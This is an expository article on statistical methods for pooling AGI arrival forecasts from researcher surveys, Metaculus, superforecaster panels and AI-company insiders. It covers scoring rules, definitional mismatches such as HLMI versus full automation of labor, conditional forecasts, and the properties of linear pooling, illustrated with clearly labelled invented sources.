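# Combining AGI arrival forecasts from surveys, forecasting platforms and insiders

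## Arrival distributions and where they come from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Other writers set the bar higher or lower. Several groups publish forecasts of when such systems will arrive, and the central dates they gave in 2026 run from 2027 to the 2040s. Forecast combination is the branch of statistics that turns several forecasts into one. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea back at least to Francis Galton, who noticed in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the real weight.

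The natural form for an AGI forecast is an *arrival distribution*, which assigns a probability to every possible arrival date and to the possibility that AGI never arrives. A single year would leave out the forecaster's uncertainty.

### Three invented sources

Three invented sources, A, B and C, carry the arithmetic. They stand for no real forecaster.

| Invented source | To end 2030 | 2031–2040 | 2041–2060 | Later or never |
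|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 25% | 30% | 35% |

Time is measured from the end of 2026, and each source's probability is spread evenly within each dated period. A's probability is therefore 15% for each of the four years 2027 to 2030, and B's is 4% for each year of the following decade. The last column is undated and combines outcomes such as "AGI in 2075" with "no AGI, ever".

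The *cumulative probability* at a date is the probability that AGI has arrived by then. For B it is 30% at the end of 2030, 70% at the end of 2040 and 90% at the end of 2060. A *quantile* is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches a given level, and the *median* is the 50% quantile. B's cumulative probability rises by four percentage points a year from the end of 2030, so its median is the end of 2035. The same calculation gives a median of the end of April 2030 for A and the end of 2050 for C.

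Some quantiles can't be dated. C's curve reaches only 65% by the end of 2060, so its 75% quantile falls in "later or never", and the table doesn't show whether that quantile is a date after 2060 or doesn't exist.

The *odds* for a probability p are p/(1−p). For AGI by the end of 2030, A's 60% becomes odds of 1.5, B's 30% becomes 0.43 and C's 10% becomes 0.11. The natural logarithms of these, the *log odds*, are 0.41, −0.85 and −2.20. Log odds are zero at 50% and stretch both ends of the probability scale. Going from 1% to 0.1% is a change of less than one percentage point, but in log odds it is as large as going from 50% to 9%. Whether this stretching is desirable matters a lot when people average forecasts.

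### Judging a forecast

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 of the 100 days to which she gave a 30% chance of rain. But if it rains on 30% of days in her city, she can be perfectly calibrated by forecasting 30% every day, which doesn't help anyone plan around the rain. A useful forecast also needs *sharpness*, which is how concentrated its distribution is. The middle half of A's probability spans about eight years (August 2028 to the end of 2036), compared with almost sixteen for B (April 2030 to the end of 2045). A is therefore sharper, though not necessarily right. Wang and colleagues list both properties as considerations in choosing how to combine probabilistic forecasts.

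A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The *logarithmic score*, in the version where lower is better, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For "AGI by the end of 2030", the invented sources would score as follows.

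| Invented source | Brier, if AGI arrives | Brier, if not | Logarithmic, if AGI arrives | Logarithmic, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (60%) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| B (30%) | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| C (10%) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |

Both rules are *proper*, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose B really believes 30% and wonders whether to report some other number p. The expected Brier score is

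$$0.3(1-p)^2 + 0.7p^2,$$

which is 0.21 at p = 0.3, 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.30 at p = 0. The minimum sits exactly at the honest answer, and the same holds for any other belief. Compare a rule that looks just as reasonable, the plain distance between probability and outcome. Its expected value for B is 0.3 + 0.4p, so B would do best by reporting zero. A tournament run on that rule would teach its forecasters to exaggerate.

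The two proper rules differ in how heavily they penalise confident errors. A Brier score for a yes-or-no question can't exceed 1, but the logarithmic score has no upper limit, and a forecaster who gave 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. The AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes AI forecasts, has a model of AI progress whose most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that this seems to have happened, on their reading of an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. If so, the model's logarithmic score on that question is worse than 3.2, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.69. One miss at 4% doesn't prove that the model is badly calibrated, but the group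 now treats it as wrong and is looking for the reason.

Nobody can score an AGI forecast this way yet, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Any claim that one source is better calibrated about AGI therefore rests on its record with other questions, which usually cover much shorter periods.

### Who publishes what

The largest surveys of researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that has run the same series since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the October 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One main target was *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a probability and a year.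 Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The resulting arrival distribution gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

The questionnaire asked for forecasts in two ways. Half the respondents got fixed years and supplied probabilities, while the other half got fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied years. A perfectly coherent person would trace the same curve either way, but the fixed-years group reached 50% for HLMI after 34 years and the fixed-probabilities group after 17. The change of wording therefore moved the median by 17 years, which is more than the difference between some of the rival sources. AI Impacts puts the anonymised individual answers online, so readers who disagree with how they were averaged can redo the calculation.

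Other surveys report the share of respondents who chose each arrival window, which is not a probability distribution over arrival dates. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. These shares add up to 66%, but that doesn't mean the respondents on average gave AGI a 66% chance of arriving within five years. If ten people each think that arrival within two years has a 55% chance, all ten may tick the two-year box, and the poll will then show 100% for that window even though their average probability is 55%.

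On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, people enter whole probability distributions and can revise them at any time, and the platform keeps a running aggregate. (Prediction markets aggregate forecasts through prices, since a contract that pays one dollar if an event happens trades at roughly the event's probability.) An old copy of the page for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), with 1,499 forecasters, shows a curve, a median of April 2030, quartiles (the 25% and 75% quantiles) of October 2026 and April 2038, and a separate 1.7% probability for dates after 2199. By October 2025 the displayed median was June 2033, with quartiles of October 2028 and June 2045. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice organisation, warns that Metaculus forecasters seem to be unusually interested in AI.

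Superforecasters are people with excellent records in tournaments on political and economic questions. Their panels usually publish a few quantiles or the probability for one date. Their forecasts can still differ widely. In 2022, according to 80,000 Hours, a panel of 33 superforecasters gave a median probability of 25% that AGI would arrive by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a forecasting group much more engaged with AI, gave about 28% by 2030 on the same definition. Part of the gap is due to timing, since ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, and part is due to who was asked. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys experts, experienced forecasters and the public and checks their accuracy over time, according to Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report.

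Insiders provide the least information about their probability distributions. Leaders of AI companies mostly name a date or a range, which 80,000 Hours reports as two to five years away and Sarma and colleagues report as one to four. These leaders see the next generation of models before anyone else, and 80,000 Hours credits them with having been among the most accurate about recent progress. But they also have money to raise, and they seldom define the event they are forecasting. Research papers sometimes give only a date too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) includes "some tentative extrapolations" that point to the automation of months-long AI research projects by mid-2028, but it attaches no probability to that date. Anyone combining such a date with other forecasts has to assume a probability distribution for it.

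The AI Futures Project is outside the companies but relies on data from inside them. Its members publish two kinds of forecast under their own names. The first is the output of their model. The second, which the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* calls "all-things-considered", adds the members' own adjustments. The second kind is the one to pool because it reflects what the members believe.

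Many of these sources already combine many people's forecasts. The Metaculus curve summarises about 1,800 people, and the 2023 AI Impacts curve is based on 1,714 answers to the HLMI question. The AI Futures Project also runs an open survey, which its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* summarises as the median of the individual medians, 2030 for human-level AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the respondents as mostly junior AI professionals of a kind common in the AI safety community. Averaging such sources with equal weights counts one blogger as much as 1,714 researchers. This is an implicit choice, though it may be the right one if the blogger knows more.

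### Recent figures

The AI Impacts survey published in September 2026 is the fourth in the series. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, puts the response rate at 10%, with 1,580 respondents in the analysis. The team that ran the survey thinks it probably underweights researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues used for sampling.

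| Forecast | Date of the forecast | Target event | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, in a copy kept by Longterm Wiki | 15 March 2026 | First general AI system devised, tested and publicly announced (four conditions, including robotics) | 50% by September 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey, from Portfolio | Answers from December 2024, published September 2026 | HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
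| AI Futures authors, from Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | "Likely" in 2027, absent a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| The same authors | 10 November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028, on the same assumption |

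Each row forecasts a different event. The survey also asked when all occupations would be automated, which sounds nearly the same as HLMI, and the forecast was 2098.

The dates in the second column matter as much as the figures, because forecasts in this field can move fast and the researchers answered almost two years before the AI Futures forecasters did. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), changed little. After METR's subsequent estimate, Eli Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher went from about 2030 to 2027, as thezvi quotes him in *Quickly, There's No Time*. thezvi read the same evidence and still puts the probability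 of that event in 2027 at under 50%.

### One distribution to plan by

Pooling gives a decision-maker a single distribution to act on. Suppose a ministry must buy a safeguard in full or not at all, and the safeguard is worth its price only if the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is above 20%. The ministry should buy it according to A and B, but not according to C.

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios, and they point out that defence planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on how probable each one is. That works for deciding which futures deserve a plan. But once the plans compete for the same budget, planners end up weighting the futures, whether or not they write the weights down.

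The ministry can't get the weighting from a list of medians. Suppose a fourth invented source gives 5% to the years up to 2030, 90% to 2031–2040 and 5% to everything after. Its median is the end of 2035, the same as B's. But B gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and the fourth source gives it 5%, so the ministry should buy the safeguard if it uses B's forecast but not if it uses the fourth source's. Wang and colleagues make the more general argument that point forecasts without a measure of their uncertainty give too little information for decisions. The ministry can't recover the 60%, 30% and 10% that the three original sources gave for its date from their medians of April 2030, the end of 2035 and the end of 2050, let alone the single probability it needs.

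## Forecasts of different events and conditional forecasts

The ministry could compare A, B and C because all three forecast the same event. Every pooling rule depends on this. A formula will combine 60% from one source with 10% from another even if the first meant software that can do office work and the second also required robots that can do plumbing. Whoever does the pooling therefore has to check the definitions beforehand, because they usually differ between AGI forecasts.

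### Two questions to the same researchers

The 2023 AI Impacts survey shows how much the choice of event can affect a forecast. Grace and colleagues asked one group of respondents about HLMI (every task) and another about *full automation of labor* (FAOL), the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. They told both groups to leave aside work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to think of "feasibility, not adoption". The FAOL group, which was smaller, with 774 answers, gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. For HLMI, the corresponding years were 2027 and 2047.

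The researchers put FAOL 69 years after HLMI, but it should arrive no later than HLMI. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation.

The gap between the two curves has to come from the questions rather than from differences in what the respondents know. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and the groups differ in size only because the team wanted more answers to some questions than to others. Optimists, pessimists and people with inside knowledge should therefore have ended up in both groups in roughly equal proportions. Chance always leaves some imbalance, but hardly enough to explain a gap of seven decades in groups this large. A compromise between the two curves would correct for a difference in knowledge that doesn't exist.

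The gap between HLMI and FAOL forecasts also appears in the raw answers tabulated in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), so curve fitting doesn't explain it either. Respondents asked for the number of years until a 50% chance gave a median of 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Those asked for the probability within 20 years gave medians of 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

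Grace and colleagues don't know which feature of the questions is responsible. Only the HLMI group read an instruction to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The FAOL group first had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think more about the hard cases. In the 2024 preprint of the paper, Grace and colleagues also suspect, from testing the questions, that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or that they may take FAOL to mean that employers have actually adopted the machines. Sarma and colleagues make this second mistake when they describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the question explicitly excluded.

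The instruction about disruption can't explain the gap alone. In Adamczewski's table of the original curves, HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, while FAOL doesn't reach even 20% until 2051. Suppose someone holds both of these beliefs and accepts that HLMI would bring FAOL with it. If the instruction explained the whole gap, this person would have to think that science has less than a 40% chance of continuing undisrupted until 2047, since 40% of 50% is already 20%. There is little reason to think that the average respondent was so pessimistic.

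The gap also recurs. The first three rows below are from Grace and colleagues and the last is from Portfolio, which reports that the survey team still can't explain the size of the gap.

| Answers given in | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

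### Averaging over definitions

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI able to do all desk work will exist by the end of 2030, and a 10% chance that AI able to do all physical work too will exist by then. The average is 20%. If only the desk-work system exists at the end of 2030, the 20% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64 if we count that system as AGI and 0.04 if we don't. The forecast gives no basis for choosing between these scores, because the forecaster didn't assign a 20% chance to either event.

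The 20% would be a real probability if someone tossed a fair coin to choose a definition and then checked whether the chosen event had occurred. A contract that mentions "AGI" without defining it creates a similar situation, where the weights would be the chances that a court adopts each definition. But a ministry buying a safeguard can find out whether the safeguard protects against desk-work systems or robots, and should use the forecast for that type of system.

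Adamczewski nevertheless merges the HLMI and FAOL answers, weighting the two questions equally, and gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He argues that the two definitions should produce the same answer, so they are two framings of one question. He also worries that people quote the results selectively. Among 20 articles citing the survey's preprint, seven reported at least one of the two results, of which six gave only HLMI and one gave both. He replies to people who object to the merger that the survey team already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differ a lot.

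I don't think the comparison quite works.

 The people in the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities groups read the same definition and differed only in the form of their answers, whereas the definition itself changes between HLMI and FAOL. Merging is right if respondents took both to mean one event, and nobody has established that they did. Adamczewski himself has only moderate confidence in this step. His suggested wording, that experts were asked about automating "all tasks or occupations", shows the difficulty. The chance that at least one of two events has happened can't be lower than the chance of the likelier one, so "either" would need a median of 2047 or earlier. "Both" would need 2116 or later. The year 2073 fits neither. (He also averages the answers differently from the survey team, but reports that this hardly moves the separate medians.)

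### Matching, ordering and lags

It is safest to pool only forecasts that define the event in the same way. For example, the three AI Futures forecasters all forecast the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In the August 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues, the medians are November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. A reader can pool these directly, but the result covers only a coding milestone and the views of three colleagues.

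Matching forecasts from different kinds of source is much harder, even when they use the same word. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to a question about "AGI". The question defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, whereas HLMI has to be cheaper than people. Metaculus includes robotics in its definition of general AI. If only forecasts with the same definition are pooled, each of these ends up in a pool of its own. Forecasters would still disagree under a common definition, and pooling is meant to handle that disagreement. Sarma and colleagues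 find that people in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

If event X requires event Y, X's cumulative probability can't exceed Y's at any date, so a forecast of one event limits the probability of the other. Suppose that A's 60% for the end of 2030 is for desk-work AI and B's 30% is for AI that does both desk work and physical work, which is what the ministry's safeguard is for. A's unstated probability for the broader capability is then between 0% and 60%, and its plain average with B's 30% is between 15% and 45%. The ministry buys the safeguard if the probability is above 20%, so it still can't tell whether to buy.

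The logical order of events is more useful for finding contradictions between forecasts than for resolving them. Under the same assumptions, one person couldn't coherently hold both the high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) forecasts, but the order doesn't determine which curve to move. Raising the FAOL curve to meet the HLMI curve gives a median of 2047, and lowering the HLMI curve to meet the FAOL curve gives 2116.

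To get a single number, the ministry has to add a *lag distribution*, a probability for each possible delay between the two events. If Y arrives in year T_Y and X follows after a lag L, then

$$P(T_X \le t) = \sum_y P(T_Y = y)\,P(L \le t-y \mid T_Y = y).$$

If the broader capability is to arrive by the end of 2030, the date by which desk-work AI must arrive depends on the lag from desk work to physical work. With a one-year lag, it must arrive by the end of 2029, which has a 45% chance according to A. With a three-year lag, it must arrive by the end of 2027, which has a 15% chance. If the two lags are equally likely, A's probability for the broader capability is the average, 30%. B's is also 30%, so the pooled probability is 30% and the ministry buys. If the lag is instead equally likely to be three years or ten, A's probability falls to 7.5% and the pooled probability to just under 19%,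 so the ministry doesn't buy. The decision therefore depends on an assumption about the lag that comes from neither A nor B.

Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a collection of forecasting questions, shows an estimated lag of 32.3 months between a weak form of AGI and the first superintelligent AI. This single figure still needs a spread around it. The lag may also depend on the first date, because if AGI comes early, progress is probably fast and the next step will probably come quickly too. The formula allows for this by conditioning the lag on y, but someone has to supply those conditional probabilities. Adding a lag can't reconcile the HLMI and FAOL answers. FAOL has to come first or at the same time, so the lag from FAOL to HLMI can't be negative, but the 2023 medians would require a lag of about minus 69 years.

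### Removing a condition

Some forecasts name a clear event but attach a condition. In April and May 2026, LEAP's panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year in which they expected this if it happens at all. The median expert put the probability of agreement at 80%. Given agreement, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' medians were 80% and 2047.

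Quoting 2050 as the year by which experts give AGI a 50% chance is therefore wrong. If q is the probability of agreement before 2100 and G(t) is the cumulative probability given agreement, the unconditional cumulative probability before 2100 is

$$F(t) = q\,G(t).$$

| By | Given agreement before 2100 | Unconditional, with q = 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

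The unconditional median is the date when F(t) reaches 50%. At that date G(t) is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, so it is the conditional 62.5% quantile. This level is halfway between the published 50% and 75% levels, and linear interpolation between their dates gives about 2057. Unconditional quantiles above 80% have no date before 2100. For a panelist whose q was below 50%, even the median would have no date before 2100.

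These figures come from multiplying one group median by another, which may not give the median of the panelists' individual products. For example, suppose three panelists put the probability of agreement at 80%, 95% and 30%, and the chance of it coming by 2050, given agreement, at 20%, 50% and 90%. The two medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the panelists' unconditional probabilities are 16%, 47.5% and 27%, with a median of 27%. If the first and third panelists swapped their 2050 answers, that median would rise to 47.5%, although neither group median would change. The shortcut is exact when the panelists rank in the same order on both answers. People who are more confident of AGI this century probably do tend to expect it sooner, so 40% may not be far off, but confirming this requires the individual answers. If those are available, it is better to convert each panelist's forecast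 before summarising.

The event here is also a verdict by the panel, so the remaining 20% covers both a world without AGI before 2100 and a world where AGI exists but half the panel won't call it that. An earlier LEAP question also had a problem with verdicts, because it asked panelists to predict what the panel would say. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thank the institute for revising its account of that question. Someone who expects 30% of a panel to choose a scenario doesn't necessarily think that scenario has a 30% chance.

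With the condition removed, LEAP and the AI Impacts researchers can be better compared by using the logical relationship between their events. Their headline medians, 2050 and 2042, look fairly close. But HLMI demands more than LEAP's AGI in both physical ability and cost, so researchers who give HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 should give the capabilities in LEAP's definition at least 50% by then. LEAP's experts give their event only about 25% by 2042, based on linear interpolation between the published quantiles. Some of that difference may come from LEAP's extra requirements, a product on sale and a panel that agrees, and some from the HLMI group's instruction to assume undisrupted science. The rest would be real disagreement, if the researchers answered the HLMI question as defined. The FAOL answers cast doubt on that, since a 50% chance by 2098 is consistent with LEAP's forecast.

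A different sort of condition appears in the AI Futures update of August 2026, where the forecasts are "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". LEAP's condition was that the event happens before 2100, so a date before 2100 without the condition had probability zero. An Automated Coder could still arrive in a world that slows down. If s is the probability of going at full speed,

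$$P(\text{by } t) = s\,P(\text{by } t \mid \text{full speed}) + (1-s)\,P(\text{by } t \mid \text{slower}).$$

Kokotajlo's median of November 2027 implies a 50% chance of arrival by that month if development continues at full speed. If the probability of full speed, s, were 70%, and the chance of arrival by then in a slower world were 10%, the unconditional chance would be 38%. Without an estimate for the slower world, the unconditional chance could be anywhere from 35% to 50%, assuming that slowing down doesn't make early arrival more likely.

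It is easy to overestimate s. A company that delays a training run by a few weeks for safety tests is arguably no longer going as fast as is technically feasible, so s could be well below the chance that governments leave the industry alone. But for a ministry deciding whether to slow AI development itself, the conditional forecast is the right one to use without conversion, because it describes what to expect if neither the ministry nor anyone else slows development.

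## Linear pooling

The most widely used way to get the ministry its single number is to average the probabilities. The *linear pool* gives each event E the probability

$$P(E)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,P_i(E),$$

where P_i(E) is the probability from source i and the weights w_i are non-negative and add up to one. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace the rule to a 1961 paper by the statistician Mervyn Stone, or even to Laplace. With equal weights, and with A, B and C again forecasting the same event, it gives the following.

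| Equal-weight linear pool | To end 2030 | 2031–2040 | 2041–2060 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the period | 33.3% | 30% | 20% | 16.7% |
| Cumulative probability at its end | 33.3% | 63.3% | 83.3% | – |

The pooled median falls in July 2036, and since 33.3% is above the ministry's threshold of 20%, the ministry buys the safeguard.

A linear pool is equivalent to drawing an arrival date in two steps. The first step picks a source at random, with probability equal to its weight, and the second draws a date from that source's distribution. The pooled probability of a period is the long-run share of dates that fall in it. Of the dates drawn that fall by 2030, 60% come from A, 30% from B and 10% from C, so A contributes most of the pool's near-term probability even though the weights are equal.

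The 2023 AI Impacts curve for HLMI is also a linear pool, because it averages individual respondents' curves. Its 10% by 2027 is the chance of getting a date by 2027 when drawing at random from a randomly chosen respondent's curve. The average would be 10% if every respondent gave 10%, but also if a tenth of them were certain HLMI would arrive by 2027 and the rest gave that no chance.

### Merging periods

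The pooled probability of AGI by the end of 2040 is 63.3%, whether we add the pooled period probabilities (33.3% and 30%) or average the sources' own cumulative probabilities (85%, 70% and 35%). The results match because both methods use only sums and fixed weights, so the order of the steps doesn't matter. The same holds for single years or for a continuous density. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, point out that nonlinear formulas lack this convenience because they take different forms for cumulative probabilities and densities.

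The median, unlike the mean, lacks this property. The median of the three probabilities for the years up to 2030 is 30%, and for 2031–2040 it is 25%, which adds up to 55% by the end of 2040. But the median of the three cumulative probabilities for that date is 70%.

Statisticians call the property *marginalization*. A rule has it if merging some outcomes before pooling gives the same result as merging them afterwards. So if C split its "later or never" column into "2061–2100" and "after 2100 or never", the pooled probability for 2030 wouldn't change. As Dietrich and List recount, McConway proved in 1981 that marginalization is equivalent to *eventwise independence*, which means that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities that the sources gave to that event. He also proved, as Aczél and Wagner had done a year earlier, that only linear pools qualify if there are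 at least three possible outcomes, the rule must work for any set of forecasts, and an event to which every source gives zero must get zero in the pool.

The core of the proof is short. Take two periods that don't overlap, and suppose that the sources give probabilities x = (x_1, …, x_n) to the first and y = (y_1, …, y_n) to the second. They then give x + y to the two periods combined. Let D_1, D_2 and D_12 be the formulas that turn these lists into pooled probabilities. Because the pooled probabilities must themselves add up,

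$$D_{12}(x+y)=D_1(x)+D_2(y).$$

If every source gives zero to the second period, the last term vanishes and D_12 equals D_1. Setting x to zero instead shows that D_12 also equals D_2. The same function D therefore applies to all of them, and it satisfies D(x + y) = D(x) + D(y). The only non-negative functions that satisfy this are weighted sums, and the weights must total one because the combined forecast must be certain of an outcome whenever every source is. With only two outcomes, "AGI by 2040" and "no AGI by 2040", additivity requires only that D(x) + D(1 − x) = 1, which many other rules satisfy, including averaging the log odds.

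The condition about zeros also matters. A rule that always mixed in a fixed distribution, for example by putting 10% weight on a historical base rate, would have the marginalization property but could give a positive probability to an event that every source ruled out.

A linear pool needs one weight per source for the whole timeline. This rules out trusting insiders more about the next few years and slower-moving researchers more about the middle of the century, which would otherwise be a natural choice for AGI forecasts. Dietrich and List note that weights which vary from event to event can break additivity. For example, if A gets all the weight for the years up to 2030, B for 2031–2040 and C for 2041–2060, the three periods get probabilities of 60%, 40% and 30%, which add up to 130%.

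Dietrich and List give a practical case for marginalization. It lets an analyst pool one event at a time, and nobody can shift the pooled chance of AGI by 2030 by redrawing the later periods. They also object that some events are artificial combinations, for which it makes little sense to look only at the total probability. For example, B gives "AGI either by 2030 or after 2060" 40% and C gives it 45%, but three quarters of B's figure comes from the early years and most of C's from the late ones. Fixed weights also work less well when outcomes are ruled out, as happens with every year without AGI, than when outcomes are merged.

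A linear pool can also create correlations between events that every source treats as independent. Suppose one source gives AGI by 2030 a probability of 60% and a major earthquake in Tokyo by then 40%, while another gives 10% and 20%. If both treat the events as independent, they give 24% and 2% to both happening. The pool gives 35% to AGI, 30% to the earthquake and 13% to both, so an earthquake would raise the pooled probability of AGI from 35% to 43%. In the lottery, the earthquake is evidence that the die picked the first source. Dietrich and List report that the standard alternatives have the same defect, and they doubt that a pool should preserve accidental independence at all, so the objection isn't decisive. Still, anyone who uses a pool to build scenarios out of several events should watch for such correlations.

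### Where the spread comes from

Let source i have mean arrival date μ_i and variance σ_i², and let μ be the pooled mean, which is the weighted average of the μ_i. Under the lottery, the pooled variance is the weighted average of the expected squared distance from μ under each source. For one source,

$$E_i[(T-\mu)^2]=E_i[(T-\mu_i)^2]+2(\mu_i-\mu)\,E_i[T-\mu_i]+(\mu_i-\mu)^2.$$

The middle term is zero because μ_i is that source's own mean. Averaging over the sources leaves

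$$\sigma^2=\sum_i w_i\sigma_i^2+\sum_i w_i(\mu_i-\mu)^2.$$

The first sum is the uncertainty that the sources report, and the second is their disagreement about the mean. A, B and C have no means because "never" isn't a date. If the probability of "later or never" were spread evenly over 2061–2100, the figures would be as follows, with time in years from the end of 2026.

| Invented source | Mean | Variance within the source | Squared distance from the pooled mean |
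|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.6 | 165.8 | 74.2 |
| B | 14.4 | 256.8 | 7.7 |
| C | 28.6 | 457.8 | 129.6 |
| Average | 17.2 | 293.5 | 70.5 |

The pooled variance is 364, a standard deviation of 19 years. Disagreement between the sources contributes only a fifth of the variance, even though their medians run from 2030 to 2050. The variance also depends heavily on the invented end date of the last column. Moving that date to 2200 would double the standard deviation to about 40 years without changing any probability before 2061. Quantiles are therefore better to report for AGI. The middle half of the pool runs from the end of 2029 to August 2052, almost 23 years, compared with about eight for A and almost sixteen for B.

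Wang and colleagues conclude from the second sum that diversity among forecasts widens the distribution of a linear pool and can make it underconfident. People who combine point forecasts, by contrast, are usually told to look for diverse ones, because their errors can cancel out.

Disagreement can also change the pool's shape. If two sources have bell-shaped distributions centred on 2030 and 2050, each with a standard deviation of three years, their equal-weight pool has two peaks and a standard deviation of more than ten years. Its mean is 2040, but the four years around that date get only about 0.4% of the probability, so a planner who prepared for the mean would be preparing for a date that both sources consider very unlikely. Two equally weighted bell curves of the same width form two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Published AGI distributions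 tend to be wide and have long late tails, so their peaks often merge, as those of A, B and C do. Pooling a confident forecast of 2028 with a confident forecast of 2045 would produce two peaks.

### Calibrated sources and an underconfident pool

*Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities* (Hora, 2004) showed that combining calibrated experts linearly can only make calibration worse. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) showed that, for yes-or-no events, any nontrivial weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness.

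An example shows why. Two analysts forecast 400 yes-or-no questions. On each question, each analyst sees one clue, which is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, and the two clues are independent. Each analyst forecasts 70% if their clue is favourable and 30% if it is unfavourable.

| Clues | Questions | Events that happen | Linear pool | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both favourable | 100 | 90 | 70% | 90% |
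| One of each | 200 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| Both unfavourable | 100 | 10 | 30% | 10% |

Each analyst is perfectly calibrated. The first forecasts 70% on 200 questions. Of the 100 with a second favourable clue, 90 events happen, and of the 100 without one, 50 happen, which makes 140 out of 200, or 70%. When both clues are favourable, two separate pieces of evidence point the same way and 90% of the events happen, but both analysts forecast 70%, and averaging can't produce a probability higher than the highest forecast.

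The result doesn't require independent evidence. Suppose the second analyst sees no clues and always forecasts the base rate of 50%. That analyst is also calibrated, but the pooled forecast is now 60% for events that happen 70% of the time and 40% for events that happen 30% of the time. The problem disappears only if the analysts always give identical forecasts.

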